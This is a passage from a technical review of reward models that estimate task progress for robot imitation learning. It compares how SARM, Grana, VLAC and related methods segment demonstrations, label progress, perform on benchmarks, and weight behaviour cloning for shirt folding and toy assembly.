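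This depends on the current state containing everything that matters. If a simulator records the position of a sponge but not the dirt on the table, the function cannot detect whether the robot has wiped the table. A badly chosen threshold also causes errors. If the code counts a drawer as open at 20 centimetres and the drawer slides back to 19 while the robot is holding the object, the function switches back to "open drawer". The function also needs readings that a real robot usually lacks, but code can still help to train a model that uses camera images. REDS, for example, is trained on images labelled by code.

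### Finding boundaries without labels

Several earlier methods find boundaries from patterns in the demonstrations themselves. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (Sermanet, Xu and Levine, 2017) represents each video frame with features from a network pretrained to recognise images. Its algorithm splits a video repeatedly, choosing the cuts that make the frames within each part as similar as possible. This works when subtasks look different, but the algorithm can also cut where the appearance changes for reasons unrelated to the task.

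*Universal Visual Decomposer* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) works backwards from the last frame of a demonstration. It measures how far each earlier frame is from the last one in a pretrained embedding. During the last subtask, this distance should shrink steadily as the robot approaches the goal. The method places a boundary where the distance stops following this pattern, treats the frame there as the goal of the preceding subtask, and repeats the search. A movement that temporarily takes the robot away from its goal can therefore create a false boundary.

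*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) compares demonstrations with one another. It groups similar changes of state into events, then aligns the sequences of events using a technique biologists developed to compare DNA and proteins. Events that recur in the same order across demonstrations become subgoals. The method needs several demonstrations whose events occur in a similar enough order, so it would have less to align if, for example, a table were set in a different order each time.

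RoboLongR, which Chen, Cao and colleagues published in October 2026, splits demonstrations into segments where its own predicted progress speeds up or slows down. It uses the segments mainly to create examples of tasks done in the wrong order. It takes three consecutive segments from a successful demonstration and swaps the last two. It then keeps the progress targets up to the first displaced frame and sets the rest to zero, which trains the reward model to take order into account.

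Training has two rounds. In the first, the system cuts each demonstration into equal parts and trains the reward model to predict (t/T)², where t is the current step and T is the length of the recording. In the second, it uses the model's predictions to choose new cuts:

1. Smooth the predicted progress curve over 11 frames at a time to remove small fluctuations.
2. Calculate the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends at each frame.
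3. Place a cut at each local peak in the size of the bend, provided that the peak exceeds one standard deviation of the bend sizes and lies at least five frames from any other cut.
4. If no frame qualifies, divide the demonstration into five equal parts.

The first-round target curve has the same second derivative everywhere, so the peaks must come from how the model responds to the recording. A peak may mark the moment the drawer reaches the end of its travel, but an arm suddenly blocking the camera's view could also produce one. Chen, Cao and colleagues warn that the segments "need not coincide with semantic subtasks", the parts a person would recognise.

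The rule finds at least one qualifying bend in 91% of demonstrations of opening and closing, 84% of insertion and alignment, and 78% of pick-and-place. It finds one in only 52% of demonstrations of composition tasks, so nearly half of those are split into five equal parts instead.

### The drawer task with and without labels

Suppose a demonstration of storing an object in a drawer lasts 20 seconds. An annotator follows a protocol with three subtasks, each starting when the arm begins to move towards it. RoboLongR's rule uses only the predicted progress. The table's values for predicted progress are invented but plausible.

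| Seconds | Movement | Annotator's subtask | Predicted progress | RoboLongR segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Reach for the handle | Open drawer | Stays at 0 | 1 |
| 4–7 | Pull the drawer open | Open drawer | Rises to 0.30 | 2 |
| 7–11 | Turn to the object and grasp it | Place object | Stays at 0.30 | 3 |
| 11–15 | Carry the object and lower it in | Place object | Rises to 0.65 | 4 |
| 15–17 | Return to the handle | Close drawer | Stays at 0.65 | 5 |
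| 17–20 | Push the drawer shut | Close drawer | Rises to 1 | 6 |

The annotator marks boundaries at 7 and 15 seconds. If every bend is sharp enough, RoboLongR cuts at those two moments and also at 4, 11 and 17 seconds, when the arm stops approaching something and starts to move it. This splits each of the annotator's subtasks into an approach and an action. If no bend is sharp enough, RoboLongR uses equal parts, which end at 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The cut at 8 seconds comes one second after the drawer is open, and the cut at 12 seconds comes while the object is in the air.

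During a new attempt, a classifier trained on the annotator's marks receives the first frame and roughly the last eight seconds of video. The recent frames still show the object being placed in the drawer if the robot closes it straight afterward, but if the robot pauses for ten seconds first, they show only an open drawer and then a closing one. The classifier then can't determine whether the object went in unless the camera can see inside. RoboLongR doesn't need to identify the current subtask to calculate its reward. It carries a memory of the attempt forward from the first frame, which can preserve evidence of the placement after it has left the recent frames.

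Where the recording is cut also affects which mistakes the training examples contain. Swapping the annotator's last two subtasks gives open, close, place, which is the error the reward model needs to detect. With six segments, swapping two neighbours never moves the final push ahead of the placement. Some swaps would teach the model to give zero progress to a jumbled recording in which the object still enters the drawer before it closes.

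Imperfect cuts seem to do little harm. RoboLongR also has a second, coarser set of labels that its policy uses to distinguish phases such as reaching, grasping and lifting. Templates supply the phases, and changes in the gripper, contact and object motion determine where each begins. When Chen, Cao and colleagues created the shuffled examples from these labels instead of the bends, average success on their 18 simulated tasks fell from 31.8% to 29.8%. Removing the shuffled examples reduced it to 24.3%. With three training runs per task, a difference of two percentage points could easily be noise, so the evidence for training on wrongly ordered segments is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of cutting them.

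## How is progress through the subtasks computed, and how accurate is it?

Marking subtasks fixes a few points on the progress scale, such as one third when the drawer is fully open. Training the reward model also requires a value for every frame in between. The simplest method, which takes no human effort, is to use elapsed time, so a frame 40% of the way through a successful recording gets the label 0.4. Chen, Yu and colleagues accept that this may be adequate for short tasks of fixed length, such as picking up a cup. It fails for T-shirt folding, where flattening takes a few movements in one recording and many in another, so a fully flattened shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

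Such labels give contradictory values to nearly identical images. A network trained on them with a squared-error loss minimises that error by predicting the average of those values, which blurs the difference between a flattened shirt and a half-folded one.

### Average shares instead of the clock

Chen, Yu and colleagues, who built the SARM reward model, put all recordings on one scale by crediting each subtask with its average share of the time. Over M recordings, the share of subtask k is

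aₖ = (1/M) × Σᵢ (length of subtask k in recording i ÷ length of recording i)

The shares add up to 1. Within a subtask, the label rises evenly with time. If subtask k starts at time s and ends at time e, a frame at time t gets the label

y = Pₖ₋₁ + aₖ × (t − s)/(e − s)

where Pₖ₋₁ is the total share of all the subtasks before it.

If one demonstration spends 60% of its time on flattening, 30% on folding and 10% on placing, and another spends 20%, 60% and 20%, the average shares are 40%, 45% and 15%.

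| Moment | Clock label, first demonstration | Clock label, second demonstration | SARM's label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt flattened | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Halfway through the folding time | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Shirt folded | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Shirt in the corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two recordings now agree at every boundary. The real T-shirt data show something similar. The published average shares add up to 0.35 by the time the shirt is flat under both the five-part and the eight-part subtask lists, even though the two lists come with different sets of recordings.

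Between boundaries, the label still rises with elapsed time. If an operator flattens the shirt in ten seconds and then tugs at it needlessly for another ten, flattening is labeled as half done when the shirt is already flat. The error is smaller than before because it can't exceed the subtask's share, but folding alone has a share of 0.55 in the T-shirt data. Zhang and colleagues list this among the field's general weaknesses, because real progress comes in jumps and plateaus while time-based labels rise steadily.

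### Two predictions and a rewound video

SARM uses the same formula to combine the outputs of its subtask classifier and its local-progress network. In the example above, if the classifier outputs folding and the local-progress network outputs one third, whole-task progress is 0.40 + 0.45/3 = 0.55.

The calculation uses only the most probable subtask, even if its lead is narrow. The total can therefore jump when the classifier switches between two subtasks. It stays steady if the second network adjusts its estimate to match, since "flattening complete" and "folding not yet begun" both mean 0.40. In practice, the second network doesn't always adjust. *ARM* shows a towel-folding recording in which SARM's curve climbs in steps, with abrupt changes at subtask boundaries.

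Chen, Yu and colleagues also tried to keep the network from estimating progress from elapsed time. A transformer normally receives a marker for each frame's position in the sequence, which the network could use to infer progress without using the images of the shirt. SARM attaches such a marker only to the first frame.

The progress labels described so far never fall, because Chen, Yu and colleagues excluded recordings with serious mistakes. To give the network examples of lost progress, they borrowed rewinding from ReWiND, the earlier reward model. Rewinding adds up to four earlier frames, in reverse order, to the end of a training clip. For example, a clip might show a drawer open by 5, 10, 15 and 20 centimetres, then by 15 and 10 again, so progress rises and then falls.

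Training SARM with rewinding made almost no difference on human demonstrations, where the mean squared error was 0.009 with rewinding and 0.008 without. On the robot's own attempts, the model trained without rewinding overestimated progress and missed setbacks and failures.

However, a reversed video only roughly imitates a failure. A reversed screw insertion shows the gripper drawing the screw smoothly out of the hole, whereas a robot that drops the screw ends up with an empty gripper and a screw on the table. *ARM* argues more generally that simple rewinding doesn't capture real, irregular errors. Zhang and colleagues add that artificial failures need to be physically plausible, or they may introduce flaws that a policy can exploit.

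### Resetting progress after a failure

For the Grana model, Cao and colleagues compute progress through the whole task as (k + p)/K, where k is the number of subtasks completed, p is the progress within the current subtask, and K is the total number of subtasks. Every subtask counts equally, so the scale doesn't depend on how long each subtask took. It is harder to decide what p should be when the robot fails and tries again. They took their examples of failure from recordings of real failures.

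They treat the subtask as a series of attempts. An attempt starts at zero and ends when the robot either loses its progress or reaches the end of the subtask. The way it ends determines the highest value that p reaches:

- If the subtask ends in success, p finishes at 1.
- If the subtask ends in failure, p finishes at 0.
- If a setback interrupts the attempt, p stops at its cap (0.95 for screw insertion), or proportionally lower if the attempt lasted under nine seconds.

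Progress, p, rises 20 times as fast during normal execution as during clumsy execution. In a successful ten-second attempt with five seconds of each, 0.95 of the progress comes from the normal half and 0.05 from the clumsy half. During a setback, p stays at zero.

Cao and colleagues work through a recording of the seventh subtask in the aeroplane assembly, inserting a screw:

| Seconds | What the robot does | Local progress | Whole-task progress |
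|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8.3 | First attempt at the insertion | Rises to 0.88 | 6/9 to 6.88/9 |
| 8.3–27.3 | Loses the screw, brings the drill to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw | 0 | 6/9 |
| 27.3–37.2 | Picks up the screw again and inserts it | Rises from 0 to 1 | 6/9 to 7/9 |

The robot is busy for all of the middle 19 seconds, but none of that movement puts the screw back, so it earns nothing.

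These labels depend on how and when an attempt ends. The label p is 0.53 five seconds into an attempt that will fail at eight seconds, but 0.25 five seconds into one that will succeed after 20 seconds. The two moments could look identical, yet the failing attempt gets about twice the credit. Some of the clock's inconsistency therefore remains within an attempt, although it affects only one subtask's share.

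Grana estimates progress for whichever subtask it has selected, even if the selection is wrong, so it also needs a training target for wrong selections. Cao and colleagues set the target according to the order of the list. The selected subtask gets 1 if it comes before the current one, p if it is the current one, and 0 if it comes later.

Suppose insertion is half done, so true progress is 6.5/9, but the model selects the next subtask, tightening the screw. If it kept insertion's local progress of one half, the total would be 7.5/9, a whole subtask too high. With a target of 0, the total is 7/9. If the model instead selects the subtask before insertion, a target of 1 gives 6/9. Choosing a neighbouring subtask therefore puts the total off by at most one subtask, provided that the local estimate is right, and the error is larger for subtasks further away.

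### Predicting changes instead of totals

Some models compare two moments in a task and predict how far the task progressed between them. This suits the learning problem, because every action has a before and an after, and it makes recordings that start halfway through a task as usable as complete ones. But errors accumulate when the predicted changes are added up to estimate progress on the whole task.

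Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a model, VLAC, on more than 4,000 hours of video of people and robots. It takes two images and a description of the task and outputs a signed number. For training, that number is the time between the two frames divided by the time left in the recording. In a 100-second recording, going from second 20 to second 60 covers 40 of the remaining 80 seconds, so the label is 0.5. Each prediction c then closes that fraction of the remaining gap:

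new progress = old progress + c × (1 − old progress)

Starting from 0.2, a predicted change of 0.5 brings the total to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If every prediction were perfect, the total would always equal elapsed time divided by the length of the recording, which is the same label that failed for T-shirts.

Zhai and colleagues explicitly assume that progress rises with time, and they train on successful, efficient executions to make this assumption more accurate. When two frames differ by less than 1% in their pixels, they label the change in progress as zero, so waiting earns no reward. In 5% of the sampled pairs, they use a description of a different task and also set the change to zero. They include every pair in reverse order with a negative label, which teaches the model about lost progress much as rewinding does.

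*ARM* trains its model to predict whether annotators labeled the robot as progressing, regressing or stagnant, rather than using labels based on elapsed time. A second output estimates whether the task is complete. To draw a progress curve, the system sets progress at completion to 1 and accumulates the predicted changes to get progress for the earlier frames.

Three classes record the direction of a change but not its size. Cao and colleagues point out that a dropped screw ruins the whole attempt at once, but the accumulated curve falls only gradually, so it stays near its old value just after the drop. They also note that if the setback lasts long enough, the curve can sink below the credit for subtasks the robot has already completed. With one label per second, the screw recording above would have about eight steps forward and then 19 back, leaving the total 11 steps below where insertion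 began. An annotator might mark some of those seconds as stagnant, but then the curve might not fall far enough.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scales changes in progress by the robot's position in the task. Annotators mark keyframes between subtasks. The system gives each segment an equal share of the progress scale, as Grana does, and uses time to fill in progress within the segment, as SARM does. The model then learns to predict a "hop" between two moments. For a step forward, the hop is the change in progress divided by the progress remaining to the goal. For a step back, the change is divided by the progress already made.

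From a progress of 0.5, a hop of +0.2 leads to 0.6 and a hop of −0.2 leads to 0.4. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is a hop of −0.75, whereas VLAC's formula would give −3. Hops range from −1, which returns progress to 0, to 1, which raises it to 1, so the total always stays between 0 and 1.

Small errors can still build up over a long task and make the total wrong, even if it stays in range. Tan and colleagues therefore average three estimates. One accumulates the hops, another compares the current images with images from the start of the task, and the third compares them with images of the finished task. The last two can't build up errors this way because they don't depend on earlier predictions, but they require a known start and a picture of the goal.

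### Accuracy on real attempts

Chen, Yu and colleagues tested SARM on held-out demonstrations and on the robot's own attempts. On 70 T-shirt demonstrations, its mean squared error was 0.009, against 0.019 for ReWiND. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.09 and 0.14 on a progress scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute part of ReWiND's weaker result to unstable labels based on frame position. The reference progress values follow SARM's labelling rule, so some of the gap comes from the models' different definitions of progress rather than from how accurately they estimate it from images.

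The second test used the same 36 rollouts as the comparison of marking protocols: 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures, from different stages of policy training. Predicted progress decides how each rollout is sorted:

- It counts as a success if progress ends above 0.8 and averages more than 0.6 over the last third of the attempt.
- Otherwise, it counts as a partial success if its average progress reaches the median for the unsuccessful rollouts.
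- Otherwise, it counts as a failure.

The classification score is the number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 36.

| Model | Successes right | Partial successes right | Failures right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0.94 |
| SARM without rewinding | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 0.67 |
| ReWiND | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 0.50 |
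| VLC, a fine-tuned VLM | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | −0.33 |

All four models identify successful attempts, but they differ on failed ones. In one failed rollout, the robot nearly finished folding the shirt, then crumpled it and put it in the corner anyway. SARM's progress estimate dropped when the robot crumpled the shirt, while ReWiND gave the final state a high score.

A single rollout shifts the score by 0.06, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.67 comes from five rollouts. The 0.94 is probably also slightly inflated, because Chen, Yu and colleagues say that comparing model sizes, numbers of frames and gaps between frames shaped the final design, and these comparisons apparently used the same 36 rollouts. Spacing the frames half a second apart instead of one second cut the score to 0.50, and spacing them two seconds apart cut it to 0.56. Changing the brightness of the images lowered it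 to 0.78.

SARM's lead was much smaller when the robot unloaded dishes from a rack. SARM classified 30 of 36 rollouts correctly, for a score of 0.67, and ReWiND classified 28 correctly. Rewinding also helped with partial successes and failures on this task, but SARM recognised all 12 successes without it and only 10 with it. Training on artificial setbacks may make a model more likely to detect setbacks that didn't happen.

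Tan and colleagues applied the same protocol to 180 rollouts of stacking blocks, folding T-shirts and clearing a desktop. Their model was right in 92.8% of cases and VLAC in 33.9%, no better than giving every rollout the same label. VLAC relies on one camera, which loses track of an object when the gripper hides it. Tan and colleagues blame this for VLAC's low score, but it explains little of the difference, because a one-camera version of their own model still reached 83.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had no special training on progress, also scored 83.9%.

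VLAC looks better in tests by its developers. Zhai and colleagues tested it on RoboFAC, a dataset of successful and failed attempts, and gave the model one example of each task. They measured how closely its scores followed the order of the frames, both forwards and in reverse, and combined the results on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Successful videos averaged 0.89 and failed ones 0.44. The model rated 20% of the steps in successful videos as backward, compared with 35% in failed ones. Its scores therefore do respond to failure on average, but this is far easier to achieve than judging each attempt correctly. Tan and colleagues also used the smaller of VLAC's two main versions, which has two billion parameters instead of eight.

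*ARM* reports a mean squared error of 0.0014 on 50 towel-folding recordings, compared with 0.0059 for SARM. Its model also correctly classified all 24 attempts in a separate test as final successes or failures, while SARM classified 21 correctly. The two models learned from different kinds of labels, so the comparison can't show whether predicting changes is itself the better method. The classification test was also easier than one with partial successes, because it included only 12 successes and 12 outright failures.

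### Accuracy on long assemblies

Cao and colleagues measured the root-mean-square error in subtasks, which gives large errors extra weight. A value of 0.5 means the estimate is typically off by half a subtask. They adapted four reward models to each of five long tasks using 15 labelled recordings per task, then tested them on 24 to 30 new recordings. GPT-6 Astra had no such training. For each moment, it chose a subtask from the list and estimated the progress within it, and the system combined the answers using Grana's formula.

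| Task (number of subtasks) | GPT-6 Astra | SARM | SARM2 | Robometer | Grana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit (up to 3) | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Fire engine (up to 9) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Aeroplane (up to 9) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Red car (up to 10) | 0.52 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Pupgo car (up to 18) | 1.81 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

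Grana had the lowest error on every task, 16% to 32% below that of the next best model. But the error isn't scaled to task length, which makes short tasks look easier than they are. An error of 0.16 is about 5% of the circuit task, while an error of 0.26 is 1.4% of the Pupgo car task.

Some of the other models did poorly mainly because they had too little data. With 100 labelled recordings instead of 15, SARM's error fell from 0.75 to 0.49 on the aeroplane and from 1.12 to 0.54 on the red car. Grana with 15 recordings still did better than any other model with 100. Its earlier training on short tasks explains only part of this advantage. On the aeroplane with 15 recordings, the best of the other adapted models had an error of 0.49, while Grana had an error of 0.38 without the earlier training and 0.31 with it.

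The developers made these measurements themselves, against their own labelling rule. The aeroplane and red car comparison is fairer because all the adapted models in it learned from the same labels. But an error of zero would only mean perfect agreement with the rule, which depends on hindsight.

On 50 tasks for which it had no labelled recordings, Grana's error was 0.180 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.227 for Robometer. A typical error of 18 percentage points is large for a reward that depends on small changes. Adapting to another robot was also difficult. After learning the aeroplane task on one robot and receiving ten recordings from a different one, Grana had an error of 0.45 subtasks and Robometer had 0.56. SARM2 had the highest error of the four, at 1.17 subtasks.

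#### Does dividing the task help?

Grana's lead may not come from estimating progress one subtask at a time, because it differs from its rivals in many other ways. Cao and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of the same model, both without the earlier training. One predicted whole-task progress directly, while the other selected a subtask, estimated progress within it and combined the two. On the aeroplane task, the second version reduced the error from 0.462 to 0.382 with 15 recordings, and from 0.359 to 0.311 with 100. Its figures include errors caused by choosing the wrong subtask.

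Composition made a larger difference for GPT-6 Astra. On the red car, its error fell from 1.578 to 0.524 when it identified the current subtask and estimated progress within it as separate questions. Most of that gain seems to come from identifying the right subtask, because the error changed little when Cao and colleagues kept its subtask choices but replaced its estimates of progress within each subtask with those from Grana (0.494) or Robometer (0.624).

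Composition can't make progress estimates accurate if the model often selects the wrong subtask. The untrained four-billion-parameter model on which Grana is based selected the right one only 25% of the time. With composition, its error fell from 4.54 to 3.07, which is still worse than the error of about 2.9 from always answering "halfway" on a ten-subtask task, if progress is spread evenly. Selecting the wrong subtask may also explain GPT-6 Astra's error of 1.81 on the 18-subtask car, since a longer list has more wrong options, including some far from the right one.

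Scoring with a general model is also slow and expensive. GPT-6 Astra took about 42 seconds to score one moment, and scoring a recording of just under six minutes once per second would cost about $38. Grana took 0.16 seconds per moment on one NVIDIA H100 processor, which is fast enough to score recordings in bulk but slower than the cameras, which record 30 frames per second.

### What the metrics miss

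Average error is a poor measure of how well a model detects brief events. Suppose a model is off by an average of 0.30 subtasks during a four-minute assembly. If the robot loses 0.88 of a subtask and recovers after three seconds, and the model misses the loss completely, its average error over the whole recording rises only to 0.31. Yet when the reward is based on changes in progress, those three seconds may contain the most informative actions.

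Tests of temporal order measure the rank correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames, from −1 for exactly reversed to 1 for the same order. Tan and colleagues report averages of 0.94 to 0.96 for their model across seven datasets, against 0.24 to 0.33 for VLAC. But a model that tracked only elapsed time would score 1. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that you can't tell from successful demonstrations without setbacks whether a model measures progress or elapsed time.

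The table shows how two scores that ignore what happens in a recording would do on the tests in this section. One rises evenly from 0 to 1 over every recording, and the other is random.

| Test | Steadily rising score | Random score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with frame order | 1 | About 0 |
| The same test on reversed video | −1 | About 0 |
| SARM's classification score | −0.33 | About −0.33 |
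| Drop and recovery around a failure | 0% | About 60% at one score per second |

Zhai and colleagues introduced the reversed test, which plays a successful attempt backwards and exposes models that only track elapsed time. But a model that has learned what each phase of a task normally looks like can pass the test without ever having dealt with a real failure, such as a dropped screw, because the reversed attempt contains none.

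SARM's classification test includes real failures but uses only averages and the final value of the model's progress estimates, so a model could put every setback in the wrong place and still sort the rollouts correctly. The threshold between partial success and failure is a median of the model's own scores, so a model whose estimates are all too low can still separate the two groups. The test therefore checks the order of the estimates more than their size. Ranking tests have the same limit. On a public benchmark that orders whole attempts from failed to suboptimal to successful, Grana scored 0.688 and Robometer 0.655, where 1 is perfect, but these results don't show whether a progress estimate of 0.6 means the task is 60% done.

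None of these tests shows whether a model's progress estimate depends on the instruction. A video of a drawer opening should produce a rising progress curve for "open the drawer" and a falling one for "close the drawer". Zhang and colleagues describe tests that check this by pairing videos with the wrong instruction. They warn that a smooth, plausible curve can still be wrong if the model doesn't use the instruction.

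Cao and colleagues designed two tests around setbacks and quality. The drop-and-recovery test, Down–Up, starts from a failure that annotators have marked. It compares the last score before the failure, the lowest score in the next three seconds, and the score at a later moment when the robot is doing the same subtask well. The model passes if the lowest score is below the other two by any margin, so a model whose score never falls always fails.

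At one score per second, random scores would pass this test about 60% of the time. The three-second window contains about three scores, which makes five with the one before and the one after. Each of the five is equally likely to be the lowest, so the lowest falls inside the window three times out of five. In general, if the window contains k scores, random scores pass with probability k/(k + 2). Scoring more often therefore makes the test easier to pass by chance. At 30 scores per second, random scores would pass 98% of the time.

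For this reason, Cao and colleagues pair it with a second test, Q-Rank. Annotators mark moments of good and poor execution, and Q-Rank measures how often a good moment scores higher than a poor one from the same subtask in another recording. Random scores would rank half of these pairs correctly. The team applied both tests to three versions of Robometer: the released model, one trained with Robometer's original labels, and one trained with Grana's.

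| Version of Robometer | Aeroplane: Q-Rank | Aeroplane: Down–Up | Red car: Q-Rank | Red car: Down–Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 69.0% | 57.9% | 44.5% | 68.5% |
| Original labels | 63.9% | 59.7% | 76.0% | 49.3% |
| Grana's labels | 83.8% | 70.2% | 87.0% | 84.9% |

On the red car, the released model passed the drop-and-recovery test 68.5% of the time, but it ranked good execution above poor less than half the time. Grana's labels gave the best result in all four columns, and they are the likely reason for the improvement because the model's design stayed the same. However, the 70.2% result on the aeroplane is only about ten percentage points above what random scores would achieve, and the Q-Rank figures are based on only 12 moments of poor execution per task.

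## How does imitation learning use progress, and does it help?

Behaviour cloning minimises the average imitation error over all N recorded steps:

L = (1/N) × Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the robot's observation at step i, aᵢ is the operator's action, π(oᵢ) is the policy's action, and ℓ measures the difference between the two actions. Every step counts equally, so if an operator hovers over a T-shirt for ten seconds at 30 frames per second, that adds 300 examples, as many as ten seconds of good folding. Mistakes also take time to make and repair, so a clumsy demonstration adds more examples than a clean one.

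Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026), who built *χ0*, a system for folding and hanging clothes, warn that training on such stretches can leave a robot repeating actions that make no progress. They list these loops as one of their policies' two main failures. Discarding bad recordings is a crude remedy, because a slow demonstration may contain an excellent fold, and a fast one may include a missed grasp. With a progress estimate, training can treat each second of a recording differently.

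### Reward-aligned behaviour cloning

Chen, Yu and colleagues, who built the SARM reward model, call their weighting method reward-aligned behaviour cloning (RA-BC). It works on action chunks, short runs of actions that the policy outputs together. Training handles each chunk in five steps:

1. Subtract the progress estimate φ at the start of the chunk from the estimate at its end: r = φ(t + Δ) − φ(t), where Δ is the length of the chunk.
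2. Update a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these changes. If the mean is negative, use zero instead.
3. Compute a provisional weight, (r − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ, and limit it to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Set the weight to 0 if r is negative and to 1 if r exceeds a threshold κ. Otherwise, keep the provisional weight.
5. Multiply the chunk's imitation error by its weight w, and divide the sum of these products by the sum of the weights: L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

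If the mean change is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.05, the provisional weight is 0 at a change of 0 and rises to 1 at a change of 0.04.

| Change in progress | Reason for the weight | Weight | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | Negative | 0 | 0% |
| 0.03 | 0.03/0.04 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 0.06 | Above 0.05 | 1 | 57% |

Plain cloning would weight the three chunks equally. Dividing by the total weight, here 1.75, keeps the loss from shrinking just because many chunks have low weights. The first chunk contributes nothing to the loss, even if its backward step was necessary, for example to undo a bad fold.

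RA-BC doesn't always suppress hesitation. A chunk with no change in progress gets a weight of 0.5 − μ/4σ, or 0 if that is negative. In the example, the weight is exactly 0. If the standard deviation were 0.04 instead of 0.01, the same pause would get 0.375. A reward model with noisy estimates widens the spread of the changes, so pauses get more weight.

### Folding T-shirts

Chen, Yu and colleagues collected 200 hours of T-shirt folding with a pair of remotely controlled arms. They trained four policies, all starting from π0, an openly released policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Two were trained with equal weights, one on all 200 hours and the other on the 20 hours of demonstrations that took no more than two minutes each. The other two used RA-BC on all 200 hours, one with progress estimates from ReWiND and the other with estimates from SARM. These reward models scored the recordings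 automatically, so nobody had to mark subtasks in all 200 hours.

Each chunk had 25 actions, or about 0.83 seconds, and the threshold κ was 0.01. A robot that progressed by 0.01 per chunk would finish the whole task in about 83 seconds. Chen, Yu and colleagues round this to a minute and a half and say that it corresponds to the fastest 5% of demonstrations.

Each policy had 12 trials per task, four each with a red, a blue and a black shirt. The robot had three minutes to fold a shirt that was already flat and five minutes to flatten and fold a crumpled one. The table gives the number of successes out of 12 after 20,000 and 40,000 training steps.

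| Training data | Flat, 20,000 | Flat, 40,000 | Crumpled, 20,000 | Crumpled, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, equal weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstrations of up to two minutes | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| All data, weighted by ReWiND | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| All data, weighted by SARM | 7 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

All four policies succeeded every time at picking up a shirt and putting it in the middle of the table. They differed only on the longer tasks.

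The paper's abstract compares SARM weighting with equal weights on all the data, reporting success rates of 83% against 8% from flat and 67% against 0% from crumpled. The filtered policy is a fairer baseline, because anyone with 200 hours of uneven recordings can discard the slow ones using only their durations. With this filter alone, successful trials from flat rose from one to seven. Whether the reward model is worth the extra work depends on what it adds to the filter, which is three more successes from flat and eight from crumpled.

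The filter may have failed on crumpled shirts because it removed examples of difficult flattening. Demonstrations of the full task take one to three minutes, and some are probably long because the shirt was hard to flatten. A two-minute limit would discard many of these. RA-BC can keep the useful parts of a slow recording, but it also had ten times as much data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better selection from that of greater variety.

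The two weighted policies used the same data and the same weighting rule, so the gap between them comes from the reward models. With ReWiND's estimates, RA-BC did no better than the duration filter when starting from flat. ReWiND learns from elapsed time and SARM from marked subtasks, so this is one of the few policy experiments with evidence on whether subtask labels help. However, the models also differ in design, since SARM has a separate subtask classifier.

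Chen, Yu and colleagues also report that weighted training ended with a lower loss than plain cloning, and suggest that conflicting examples hinder plain cloning. This explanation is plausible, but the two losses weight the recorded actions differently, so a lower loss doesn't by itself indicate a better policy, and the robot trials are better evidence.

### Weighted cloning on long assemblies

Cao and colleagues used a similar method with their Grana reward model to train policies to assemble a model aeroplane and a red toy car. They compare progress between adjacent frames, 1/30 of a second apart, and give each action a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0. A human action gets full weight if progress is fast enough to finish a subtask in about 9.5 seconds, and zero weight if progress falls by more than about 0.04 of a subtask per second. The thresholds for the policy's own actions are somewhat wider,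 because human demonstrations vary more in starting conditions and strategy.

These weights do not separate standing still from steady progress at the aeroplane task's average pace of 20 to 33 seconds per subtask. Both fall between the two thresholds, so both get 0.5.

In the recording where the robot drops a screw, for example, if the model's estimates matched the training labels exactly, the thresholds for human actions would give full weight to the failed first attempt and zero to the moment of the drop. The 19 seconds without progress and the successful second attempt would both get a weight of 0.5. The second attempt would get less than full weight only because progress rises about 4% more slowly than in the first. Real estimates fluctuate from frame to frame, so the actual weights would be less regular.

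Training ran in two rounds. For each task, a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations succeeded in 25% of trials. In the first round, the team added 12 DAgger recordings, in which a person corrects the policy as it runs, and trained with different weights from the same starting policy. In the second round, they started from the best first-round policy, which had succeeded in 58% of trials. They kept the original demonstrations but replaced the DAgger recordings with 12 new successful rollouts from that policy.

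| Round and task | Equal weights | Weighted by SARM2 | Weighted by Grana |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, aeroplane | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| First, car | 42% | 42% | 58% |
| Second, aeroplane | 50% | Not tested | 75% |
| Second, car | 42% | Not tested | 67% |

The second round is more informative about progress estimates. Every new rollout succeeded, so success labels couldn't be used to separate good actions from bad ones, and any benefit from weighting had to come from differences within the recordings. With equal weights, further training on the policy's own successes did not improve on the 58% it started from, although the 58% is probably a little high because the team picked the policy with the best observed result.

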